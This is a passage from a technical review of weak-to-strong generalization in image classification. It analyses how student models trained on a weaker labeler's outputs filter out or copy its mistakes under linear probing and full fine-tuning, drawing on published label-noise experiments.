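Suppose the labeler has 200 directions and the student has 100. If they share 10 directions, the expression in brackets is 29 with 1,000 weak labels and 11.9 with 10,000. If they share 90, it is 101 with 1,000 weak labels and 91.1 with 10,000. The corresponding figure for the labeler is about 200 when it has learned from many more than 200 labels, so the student removes most of the variance when they share 10 directions and about half of it when they share 90.

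The paper gives the example of two models that identify a car's make, one from the body design and the other from the logo. If noisy labels cause the first model to misidentify some design, its mistakes are almost unrelated to logos. For the second model, they act like random errors, which average out over many images.

The same factor estimates how much random label error a linear student keeps. With 40,000 weak labels, a probe trained with squared error on 768 features would keep about 768/40,000, or 2%, of any error unrelated to those features. A probe on ResNet-50's 2,048 features would keep about 5%. In the original ImageNet experiment, the ViT-B/8 student finished 10.7 points below its ceiling. That is a larger loss than we would expect if nearly all of AlexNet's errors were random, so the student probably copied mistakes that a linear probe could predict from DINO's features. The comparison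 is rough because the ImageNet student was trained with cross-entropy and made only five passes through the images.

### Image experiments on variance

*Discrepancies are Virtue* includes one test on photographs that closely fits the theory. The task was to estimate people's ages from 23,708 face images in the UTKFace dataset, with squared error as the loss. The student was a linear function of CLIP ViT-B/32 features, and the labelers were linear functions of features from five ResNets.

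Students generally beat their labelers when both training sets were large enough. PGR rose at a slowing rate with the number of weak labels, and fell as the labeler trained on more correct labels. Adding random noise to the ages in the training data raised PGR. These results fit the idea that the student removes the labeler's variance, since a labeler trained on fewer or noisier labels has more of it.

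PGR also tended to be higher with the three larger ResNets, whose features vary in more directions than CLIP's. The paper attributes this partly to a smaller relative overlap with the student's features, but its estimates of overlap can't support that explanation. Two backbones have different numbers of features, with no common order or meaning, so the team aligned them with a random rotation. This erases any real correspondence between the two sets of directions, so the measured overlap depends, on average, only on how many directions and features each model has.

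The reported values show this. CLIP has 768 features, which vary in 443 directions here. The last column is 443 times the number of directions in which the labeler's features vary, divided by the smaller of the two models' feature counts.

| Labeler | Features | Directions | Reported overlap | Overlap from counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
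| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The overlaps reported for the ColoredMNIST digits follow the same pattern to within 0.2, except that the divisor is the larger feature count. So neither experiment shows that the labelers with higher PGR represented the images more differently from the student. The matrices Xue and colleagues use avoid this problem because they compare the predictions each model can make for the same images, without matching individual features.

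The theory also applies only when noise in the labeler's training data causes most of its error. In an experiment on artificial data where the noise was no larger than the error caused by imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to beat its labeler. When the two models shared 90 directions, the student beat its labeler but did worse than if it had trained directly on the labeler's own correct labels.

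It is unclear how much of AlexNet's error on ImageNet is variance. AlexNet learned from a much larger number of correct labels than the labelers in these experiments did, so most of its errors may recur in every run.

### Comparing backbones

All three analyses imply that ceiling accuracy alone doesn't predict the gain. In the worked example, three students with perfect ceilings had gains of 0.34, 0.25 and 0 from the same labeler. Something similar may have happened on ImageNet, where replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/8 raised the ceiling much more than the student's accuracy. A linear classifier on ViT-B/8 features may be able to fit more of AlexNet's mistakes as well as more of the correct labels, although the two students also differed in other ways.

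Features that group images better make it harder for a student to learn scattered label errors, but they can make it easier to learn errors that affect an entire class.

Researchers could measure this directly for any backbone, because they have the correct labels. They would subtract the correct labels from the labeler's outputs, train a linear function of the frozen features to predict the difference, and test how well it does on new images. The better it does, the more of the labeler's error a student with those features would copy. Misfit is easier to compute because it needs no correct labels, but it can't replace this measurement because it counts both the mistakes a student rejected and the correct answers the student failed to learn.

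## Which labeling mistakes the features filter out

Two labelers with the same accuracy can produce very different students, because features filter out some mistakes but not others. To find out which, researchers can hold the number of wrong labels fixed and change only where they fall. Burns and colleagues did this with language models. Their results isolate the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is for images.

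### Mistakes that the student can predict

On the SciQ science questions, students were hardly more accurate than their labelers when the labelers used a subset of the students' own features, but they were far more accurate than their labels when the labels had the same number of random mistakes. The students whose labelers used a subset of their features agreed with those labelers on more test questions than the labelers got right, so they must have copied some mistakes.

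A third version combined the two kinds of mistake. The team took the labels from a labeler that used 300 features and flipped some of those labels at random. The student's accuracy was close to the original labeler's. The student had filtered out the random flips but kept the labeler's own mistakes.

The team then fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels for each task. Every set had as many wrong labels as a real weak labeler produced, but the team chose which labels to flip by different rules:

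- at random;
- on the longest or the shortest inputs;
- on the questions where a model trained on correct labels was least confident;
- on the questions which that model answered correctly with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but when the mistakes came from a real labeler, they often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. Students learned mistakes on the longest inputs much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect.

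In the most extreme test, the team added the weak label to every input, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR was 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Adding the confidence loss raised these figures to 4.6% and about 80%. The students had the same pretraining in both cases, so strong pretraining helped very little when the student could read the labeler's answer in the input.

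### Random and human mistakes on frozen image features

For images, the closest counterpart uses labels from people. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. The team also built a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, making 40.2% of its labels wrong.

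In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on raw pixels and on features from three frozen backbones, using either the "worst" labels or labels with random mistakes. Two of the backbones were ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet with its labels and the other on CIFAR images without labels.

| Input to the probe | Correct labels | 40% random mistakes | 40.2% human mistakes |
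|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.37% | 40.45% | 38.43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 90.17% | 87.55% | 85.32% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 92.48% | 91.13% | 87.84% |
| DINOv2 | 99.25% | 99.10% | 95.71% |

Random labeling mistakes lowered the DINOv2 probe's accuracy by 0.15 points, and human mistakes lowered it by 3.54. If we treat the share of correct training labels as the labeler's accuracy, PGR is 99.6% with random mistakes and 91.0% with human ones. The probe reproduced human mistakes much more often than random ones, but it still corrected most of them.

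Random mistakes lowered the raw-pixel probe's accuracy by less than a point, although pixels hardly group images by class. Much of the resistance to random mistakes therefore comes from fitting a simple classifier to many images, which doesn't require pretraining. But the pixel probe's ceiling was 41%, well below the accuracy of the labels, so it could not improve on them. Pretraining made the gain possible mainly by raising the ceiling.

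Zhu and colleagues also tested artificial mistakes that depend on the image, so that the content of a picture affects which wrong label it is likely to get. These are the results with DINOv2:

| Share of wrong labels | Random mistakes | Mistakes that depend on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.27% | 99.11% |
| 20% | 99.23% | 98.94% |
| 30% | 99.14% | 98.20% |
| 40% | 99.10% | 93.35% |
| 50% | 99.11% | 74.67% |

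The kind of labeling mistake hardly matters at low error rates, but at a 50% error rate it makes a 24-point difference with the same features and the same kind of classifier.

Class-dependent mistakes fall between these two kinds. Some classes are confused more often than others, but the mislabeled images are a random sample of their class. Wei and colleagues generated labels of this kind with the same confusion rates as the human labels. If workers had called a quarter of the trucks automobiles, a random quarter of the truck images received that label. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 was 9.0 points more accurate after training on these labels than on the "worst" human labels. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.2 points. The team trained all of the network's weights, so the differences may be smaller with frozen features. Still, the CIFAR-10 result shows that accuracy depends on which images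 people mislabel, as well as how many. When the team divided each class into five clusters of similar images, the way people mislabeled them differed between clusters by far more than chance would explain.

A majority vote among the three workers halved the share of wrong CIFAR-10 labels, from about 18% to 9%, but the DINOv2 probe hardly benefited. Its accuracy was 98.69% with the voted labels and between 98.65% and 98.80% with labels from single workers. The vote and the features probably corrected many of the same mistakes, which only one worker had made, and left those that people tend to share.

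### Better backbones on CIFAR-100

Each CIFAR-100 image has a label from one worker, and 40.2% of these labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on these labels with four backbones. The gain here is the probe's accuracy minus 59.8%, the share of correct labels.

| Backbone | Correct labels | Human labels | Loss (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 69.88% | 57.98% | 11.9 | −1.8 |
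| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 71.79% | 62.89% | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| DINOv2, small | 83.82% | 72.46% | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 | 92.85% | 83.17% | 9.7 | 23.4 |

The gains differ by 25 points and the ceilings by 23, but the loss from human mistakes differs by only 3 points and doesn't fall steadily as the backbone improves. Almost all of DINOv2's advantage on this task therefore comes from its higher ceiling. DINOv2 may also copy slightly fewer mistakes, since it lost 10% of its ceiling accuracy and the others lost between 12% and 17%.

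DINOv2 lost almost three times as many points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 with the same share of wrong labels. One reason is that people's mistakes on CIFAR-100 are concentrated. Most classes have fewer than four common wrong labels, and for "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar" a wrong label is more common than the right one. Even if a student sorted the images into groups that each contained only one class, it would still mislabel the groups for those three classes.

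Some of the loss comes from images that fit more than one label. Several CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers often chose "man", and a student that learns to do the same loses test accuracy.

### When the correct label wins

*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) derives a limit on how many wrong labels a linear classifier can tolerate. Contrastive learning is self-supervised pretraining that pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. The paper assumes that each class consists of subclasses, such as apples and oranges within "fruit", and that altered copies of images from the same subclass resemble each other but rarely resemble copies from another subclass.

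Under these assumptions, the features vary strongly in only as many directions as there are subclasses, and those directions line up with the correct labels. A linear classifier learns mostly along these directions, so it has little ability to memorize the label of any single image. In effect, it assigns each subclass the majority label among its training images.

Suppose all subclasses are the same size and a share $\alpha$ of the labels in each is wrong. Let $c$ be the largest share of those wrong labels that goes to any one class. The correct label then has a share of $1-\alpha$ and its strongest rival has $\alpha c$, so the correct label wins if

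$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The paper's theorem gives this limit minus a correction for subclasses that are less compact. With ten classes and random mistakes, $c$ is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. If all the mistakes go to one class, the limit is 50%. The random-noise experiments by Zhu and colleagues closely match the 90% limit. Their DINOv2 probe was 98.8% accurate with 70% of the labels wrong, 95.5% with 80% wrong, and 10.1% with 90% wrong.

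The limit applies only if the mistakes are spread evenly over the subclasses. If a labeler calls every orange a ball, the student gets every orange wrong, no matter how few labels are wrong overall.

Zhu and colleagues handle uneven mistakes by giving each image its own measure of how much the labels reveal. Let $\eta_i(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ truly belongs to class $i$, and $\tilde\eta_i(x)$ the probability that the labeler assigns it to that class. Their measure, the relative signal strength, is

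$$\min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)}$$

For an image that is certainly a cat, the signal is how often the labeler says "cat" minus how often it gives the most common wrong label. If the labeler says "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 30%, the signal is 0.3. If "dog" is more common than "cat", the signal is zero. The paper proves that no learning method can reliably do well on images with zero signal if it has only the noisy labels and makes no further assumptions. More labels help when the signal is weak but positive, but when it is zero they only increase the student's confidence in the wrong answer.

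The team estimated that at most about 4% of CIFAR-10 images have zero signal under the "worst" human labels. This is close to the 3.54 points of accuracy that the DINOv2 probe lost, but the two figures are not independent. The team made the estimate by comparing a probe trained on correct labels with one trained on human labels, and two probes whose accuracies differ by 3.54 points must disagree on at least 3.54% of the images.

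### Random mistakes that get through

Even random mistakes can do a lot of damage if there are few images and the probe is too flexible. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained probes on three frozen backbones, each pretrained with ImageNet's labels, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40% of the labels randomly wrong.

| Backbone | Features | Correct labels | Random mistakes, default probe | Random mistakes, tuned probe |
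|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.9% |

The tuned probes used 4,000 of the images for training and 1,000 correctly labeled ones to choose how strongly to penalize large weights. EfficientNet-B0 had the highest ceiling but the worst default result, 11 points below the accuracy of its own labels.

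To find out why, Wang and Zhang restricted the probes to the directions in which the features vary most. With about 60 directions instead of 1,280, the EfficientNet-B0 probe reached 85.0%. The first 40 directions contained over 98% of the separation between the class averages. The remaining directions added little information about the classes but let the probe memorize wrong labels. Keeping the same number of random directions also helped, though less, so both the smaller number and the choice of directions mattered.

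The DINOv2 probes above had ten times as many images, and Zhu and colleagues also tuned them, using held-out noisy labels rather than correct ones to compare settings. This works for random mistakes because no probe can predict them. If a labeler's mistakes were systematic, the same check would give a higher score to a student that copied them.

The original ImageNet experiment had only 40 images per class, compared with 500 in these tests. Its students may therefore have memorized some scattered mistakes in addition to learning systematic ones, although their short training would have limited the memorization.

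### Similar errors and smaller improvements

If students copy the mistakes they can predict, a labeler whose mistakes resemble the student's own should be less useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with language models. They started from error consistency, a measure that other researchers had developed to compare image classifiers with people. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, then

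$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For AlexNet at 56.6% and its ViT-B/8 student at 64.2%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 52%. If they were in fact both right or both wrong on 76% of images, $k$ would be 0.5.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which would be misleading with 1,000 classes. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, counts them as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices.

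One study trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from each of four labelers of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 tasks. The more similar a student's predictions were to the labeler's before this training, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. But a student that starts far behind its labeler both makes different mistakes and has more to learn. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement. *Discrepancies are Virtue* cites the result as agreeing with its theory that students inherit errors in the feature directions they share with the labeler. The correlation doesn't establish that similarity limits improvement, because the study didn't vary similarity while keeping the models' abilities the same.

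Goel and colleagues also measured how often students avoided their labelers' mistakes. On questions that the labeler got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the labeler got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. They take this second result as evidence that students also learn new things from their labelers. The evidence is weak if the tasks were two-way choices, as they were for Burns and colleagues, because guessing would be right half the time.

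The same counts would be easy to make for image students. They would show whether backbones with similar ceilings repeat different shares of AlexNet's mistakes, which accuracy alone can't show.

### What to expect from a real image labeler

AlexNet always gives the same image the same label, so its mistakes are deterministic. They can appear random only relative to student features that don't capture what caused them. A linear probe on DINO's features can't reproduce AlexNet's labels exactly, and the projection theorem implies that this makes a gain possible.

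Many of AlexNet's mistakes probably involve classes that look alike. For example, its scores for "tabby" and "tiger cat" may be so close that a small detail of the lighting decides between them. If DINO's features don't record that detail, the mistakes look random to the student, which can correct them as long as AlexNet is right more often than not for each kind of cat. If AlexNet usually picks "tabby" for both, the student learns to do the same.

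Unusual views are another likely source of mistakes. Suppose a class has 1,300 photographs of school buses, 1,200 from the side and 100 from above. AlexNet labels 70% of the side views correctly but only 10% of the overhead views, and it labels most of the other overhead views "trailer truck". If the features group all the buses together, the most common label in the group is "school bus", and the student corrects the overhead views too. If the features group the overhead views separately, the most common label in that group is "trailer truck", and the student copies the mistake. Both backbones would have the same ceiling, because a student trained on correct labels would label all the buses "school bus" in either case.

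Fixed features can correct a labeling mistake when they place the image among others that the labeler mostly gets right. Randomly flipped labels nearly always meet this condition, because the experimenter spreads them evenly over every group of images. A real labeler's mistakes are concentrated in images that are hard for it to classify, so in some groups the most common label is wrong.

AlexNet mislabels 43% of ImageNet's test images, close to the 40% of wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 experiments. With plain training, its ViT-B/8 students had PGRs of 41.5% and 61.0%, far below the DINOv2 probe's 99.6% with random mistakes on CIFAR-10. The kind of mistake can't explain the whole difference, because the ImageNet students also had a weaker backbone, a hundred times as many classes and far fewer images of each. But on CIFAR-10, with about the same number of wrong labels, the probe's PGR fell to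 91% with human mistakes and 85% with mistakes that depend on the image.

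## Linear probing compared with full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning usually raises the highest accuracy a student can reach, because the backbone can adapt to the task. But training the backbone on the labeler's mistakes can also change the features that would otherwise have filtered those mistakes out.

### How fine-tuning damages good features

Fine-tuning normally starts with a pretrained backbone and a new classifier with random weights. Each update changes the backbone to reduce the current classifier's errors, even if that classifier is still useless.

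Suppose a backbone outputs two features. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 0 for both. The classifier multiplies the features by its weights $w$, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. If $p$ is the probability it gives to "cat" for an image with that label, an update pushes the image's features in the direction

$$(1-p)\,w$$

A random classifier might have the weights (0.1, 0.5). It gives a cat image a 52% chance of showing a cat, so the push on the image's features is about (0.05, 0.24), mostly along the second feature, which was unrelated to the classes. The push on dog images is in the opposite direction, so the training images remain easy to tell apart. But images unlike the training images may not move the same way, and the classifier now relies partly on the second feature, which is meaningless for them.

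Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed this problem in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and proposed training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning everything starting from the probe's weights. In the example, a trained probe might have the weights (4, 0) and give the cat image a 98% chance of being a cat. The push is then (0.07, 0), which is less than a third as large and entirely along the useful feature. Across ten datasets, ordinary fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than probing on familiar kinds of images and 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Probing before fine-tuning was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both, by 1 point on familiar kinds and 10 points on unfamiliar ones.

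Those experiments used correct labels. Wrong labels cause a second problem, which a good starting classifier doesn't solve. Suppose 30 of 100 cat images have the label "dog", at random. A probe can't tell the 100 images apart, so it learns to give each of them a 70% chance of showing a cat. Each of the 70 correctly labeled images then gets a push of 0.3 toward the cat side, and each of the 30 mislabeled ones gets a push of 0.7 toward the dog side. The pushes total 21 in each direction, so they cancel and the group as a whole doesn't move.

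The effects of labeling errors cancel out only if the model's predictions for the images have to change together. A backbone with 85 million adjustable weights can change them separately, by picking up on details that happen to distinguish the mislabeled photographs, such as a fence in the background. After enough passes through the data, the model classifies the mislabeled cats as dogs, and it may do the same with a new photograph of a cat by a fence.

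### Human mistakes on CIFAR

Zhu and colleagues applied Kumar's remedy, linear probing followed by fine-tuning, to CIFAR images labeled by online workers and compared the resulting student with a linear probe. About 40% of the workers' labels are wrong, including in the "worst" set for CIFAR-10.

| Backbone | Dataset | Probe, correct labels | Fine-tuned, correct labels | Probe, human labels | Fine-tuned, human labels |
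|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 95.9% | 85.3% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 94.1% | 87.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2, small | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.2% | 91.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 82.3% | 62.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2, small | CIFAR-100 | 83.8% | 90.0% | 72.5% | 64.8% |

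Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing in all six cases with correct labels, but less accurate in five of them with human labels, by up to 24 points. When some labels are wrong, fine-tuning beats linear probing only if the accuracy it gains with correct labels exceeds the extra accuracy it loses to the wrong ones. For DINOv2 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy with correct labels by 2 points, but the loss from human mistakes grew from 5 points to 31. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy with correct labels by 10.5 points and the loss grew by slightly less, so fine-tuning was better by a point.

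Better features did not visibly protect the fine-tuned students from label errors. DINOv2 had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, but after fine-tuning on human labels it was less accurate than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Its gain over the labels was 31 points with a linear probe and under 8 with fine-tuning.

Linear probing and fine-tuning gave closer results when fewer labels were wrong. With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 89.2% to 92.0%. With about 18% wrong, the two procedures were within a point of each other. DINOv2 did better with a probe at both error rates, by 1.5 points at 9% and by 6 to 7 points at 18%.

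Zhu and colleagues tuned their probes carefully, but they don't report the learning rate or duration of their fine-tuning. The size of the damage may therefore be due as much to the settings they chose as to fine-tuning in general.

### Random mistakes, with conflicting results

In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference using random label errors. They trained a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise. Over five runs, full fine-tuning averaged 46.3% accuracy and linear probing 74.7%. The fine-tuned students were slightly less accurate than the labels they learned from. Their accuracy also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 0.1 for linear probing.

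Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. The team's "linear probing" trains the last two layers, so it may be more flexible than a true linear probe. Fine-tuning also scored lower even with correct labels (74.9% against 81.0%), which is unusual and suggests that the training settings did not suit it. About 6 points of the 28-point gap were therefore present before any labels were changed.

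Part of the damage may also have been to how the student ranked classes, since the correct class was still in its top five for 76.1% of test images, compared with about 5% expected from a student that had lost all class information.

Fine-tuning does not always fail at this noise level. Moturu and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on ten medical image datasets. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of colon tissue, 50% noise lowered accuracy only from 95.5% to 92.9%. On TissueMNIST, which shows kidney cells, the same noise level lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 31.8%.

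Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, compared the two procedures on six backbones, again with CIFAR-100. They searched for good training settings for each model, then fine-tuned for 5 epochs or trained a probe for 20. MSN is the self-supervised method that also appeared in the clustering experiments, and ConvNeXt-T is a small, modern convolutional network. These are the accuracies at the end of ordinary training:

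| Backbone | Fine-tuned, 60% random mistakes | Probe, 60% | Fine-tuned, 90% random mistakes | Probe, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 77.4% | 74.7% | 49.6% | 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 75.1% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 80.2% | 69.8% | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| MSN ViT-B | 67.1% | 56.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% |
| Masked autoencoder ViT-B | 61.7% | 47.1% | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.6% | 63.7% | 1.4% | 34.0% |

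(The paper gives the masked autoencoder's best accuracy during fine-tuning at 60% as 60.3%, below its final accuracy, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

With 60% of the labels wrong, fine-tuning did better than the linear probe for all six backbones. With 90% wrong, the probe did better for four of them. The comparison was also run with generalized cross-entropy, a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns very low probability. Fine-tuning then did better for five backbones at 60%, and the probe did better for all six at 90%.

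These results are hard to reconcile with those of Moturu and colleagues from the procedure alone. Both teams fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, yet the model reached 77.4% accuracy with 60% of the labels wrong in one study and 46.3% with 50% noise in the other. The pretrained weights may have differed. The training also differed, since Ahn and colleagues tuned the settings and stopped after half as many epochs.

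The probes also had problems. With 90% wrong labels, the ordinary probe on ViT-B/16 features memorized many of the mistakes. Changing the loss raised the probe's final accuracy from 39.5% to 80.9%, so the features were evidently good enough for a probe to filter out most of the wrong labels.

The kind of label mistake mattered more than whether the students were fine-tuned or probed. In another test, Ahn and colleagues changed 40% of the labels, always relabeling mistakes from a given class as the same wrong class. After ordinary training, the fine-tuned students scored between 53% and 62% and the probes between 37% and 57%. The labels were 60% correct, so almost none of the twelve students were more accurate than their labels, and the largest gain was under 2 points. The same backbones gained at least 21 points when fine-tuned on labels with 60% random mistakes.

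### Filtering the labels before fine-tuning

Ahn and colleagues' own method, TURN, combines the two procedures and removes suspicious labels in between:

1. It trains a probe on all the weak labels, using generalized cross-entropy.
2. It calculates the loss on each image's label. A high loss means that the model considers the label unlikely.
3. For each class, it fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps images that probably belong to the curve with the lower losses.
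4. It draws the same number of these images from each class and fine-tunes the whole network on them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 at the start of each epoch, using the updated network.

The team tested the parts of the method with 90% random mistakes:

| Training | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe only, generalized cross-entropy | 80.9% | 61.1% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning on all labels | 45.9% | 47.5% |
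| Filtering and fine-tuning without a probe | 45.5% | 30.1% |
| Probe, one round of filtering, fine-tuning | 83.0% | 60.8% |
| Probe, repeated filtering, fine-tuning | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The second row tests Kumar's remedy, which is to start fine-tuning from a good probe. The ViT-B/16 student still lost 35 points when the team fine-tuned it on the unfiltered labels. The third row shows that filtering without the probe also failed. The team could use the probe to recognize correct labels because the frozen features already grouped the images, so most of the gain came from the pretrained features before the backbone changed. For ViT-B/16, fine-tuning then added only 2.4 points.

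TURN also reached 87.3% with ViT-B/16 when 40% of the labels were wrong and the mislabeled images in each class all got the same wrong label. The correct label was still the most common one in each class. But a real labeler's wrong labels can outnumber its correct ones in some groups of similar images, as with the overhead school buses. The probe then learns the wrong class for those images, so the wrong labels have a low loss, and the filter keeps them and discards the correct ones.

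### Early stopping

A network usually learns patterns shared by many images before it memorizes exceptions. If wrong labels are scattered, their effects on the shared patterns mostly cancel, and the network has to train longer to fit the wrong labels one by one. Early stopping ends training before the network fits them.

Ahn and colleagues report each student's best accuracy during training as well as its final accuracy, which shows how much there is to gain. These are the results for ordinary training on CIFAR-100, including two larger models:

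| Backbone | Random mistakes | Fine-tuned, best | Fine-tuned, final | Probe, best | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 60% | 88.6% | 77.4% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 64.6% | 39.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 81.2% | 60.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 63.3% | 38.6% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

Trained on labels that were 90% wrong, the fine-tuned ViT-L/16 reached 84.4% accuracy at its best epoch but had lost 31 points by the end of its fifth. Fine-tuning and probing differed by 3 points for this backbone at the best epoch, so the stopping point mattered far more than the choice of which weights to train. If the team had compared only the final accuracies, probing would have appeared better by almost 8 points.

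Finding the best epoch requires a way to measure accuracy. If the label errors are random, held-out images with equally unreliable labels are enough. When 60% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, a student with 88.6% accuracy should agree with about 35.5% of the held-out labels, and one with 77.4% accuracy with about 31.1%. A few thousand images would suffice to detect this difference.

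The same check can fail with a real labeler, because a student's agreement with the held-out labels rises as it copies systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues ran into this problem with language models. In some experiments, large students began to copy the labeler's mistakes before finishing one pass through the training data. Using correct labels to choose when to stop training gave better results, but the team did not count this as a valid method because correct labels would not be available in the situation the experiment simulates.

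### A gain without linearly separable classes

The fine-tuned students in *Vision Superalignment* are the clearest evidence that a gain does not require strong linear separability. The student was a ViT-B pretrained as a masked autoencoder on unlabeled ImageNet images. For ImageNet, the team fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on only the outputs of a ResNet-50 labeler. They repeated the experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

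| | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 80.4% | 67.4% |
| Student, ordinary training | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.4% | 71.7% |
| Student, adaptive confidence loss | 82.5% | 72.0% |
| Ceiling | 83.5% | 75.3% |
| PGR, ordinary training | 62% | 53% |
| PGR, adaptive confidence loss | 68% | 58% |

(The iNaturalist labeler's accuracy follows from the reported gain. The text describes the 2018 edition of the dataset, with 8,142 species, although the table's caption names the 2019 edition.)

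The student gained 2 points with full fine-tuning, but it would have had no chance of a gain if its pretrained features had been frozen. *Battle of the Backbones* gives a linear-probe accuracy of 67.7% for a masked autoencoder of this size, so a probe on these features would be almost 13 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 even if all its training labels were correct.

Pretraining can't have made these classes linearly separable, but it may still have produced most of the information needed to classify the images, in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use. Kaiming He and colleagues closed about two thirds of the gap between probing and full fine-tuning by fine-tuning only the last block of a larger masked autoencoder, so a small change to that model made much of the class information linearly separable. Alternatively, the student may have learned many new features from the labeler's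 outputs on more than a million images. The *Vision Superalignment* results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the team did not measure the features before and after fine-tuning or, in this experiment, train the same transformer from random weights.

Ahn and colleagues saw the same advantage for fine-tuning when the label errors occurred naturally. They used WebVision, a dataset of photographs found by searching the web for ImageNet's class names. With the masked autoencoder, fine-tuning ended at 65.6% and the probe at 48.0%. With ResNet-50, whose features already suited these classes, the probe did better, ending at 84.7% against 76.4% for fine-tuning. Changing the features could improve the masked autoencoder's results much more.

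#### The images the labeler had already seen

The problem with the gains in *Vision Superalignment* is that the labelers had probably trained on the same images they labeled for the student. *Vision Superalignment* does not state which images the labelers learned from or describe keeping the two sets separate. A ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy has almost certainly trained on ImageNet's standard training images with their correct labels, and the student was fine-tuned on the same collection. Burns and colleagues instead had AlexNet label images that it had not seen in training, so the labels were about as accurate as AlexNet is on the test images.

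A network is usually more accurate on images it has trained on than on new ones. The student's labels were probably more than 80.4% correct, because the labeler had trained on the same images and partly memorized the right answers. The problem could be worse on iNaturalist, which averages only about 54 training images per species, if that labeler also trained on the images it labeled. The student still finished 3.7 points below its ceiling there, so the labeler's outputs were not as good as correct labels. But the gains may overstate what the student would achieve with labels for images the labeler had not trained on. Training the labeler on half of the images and the student on the other half would show by how much.

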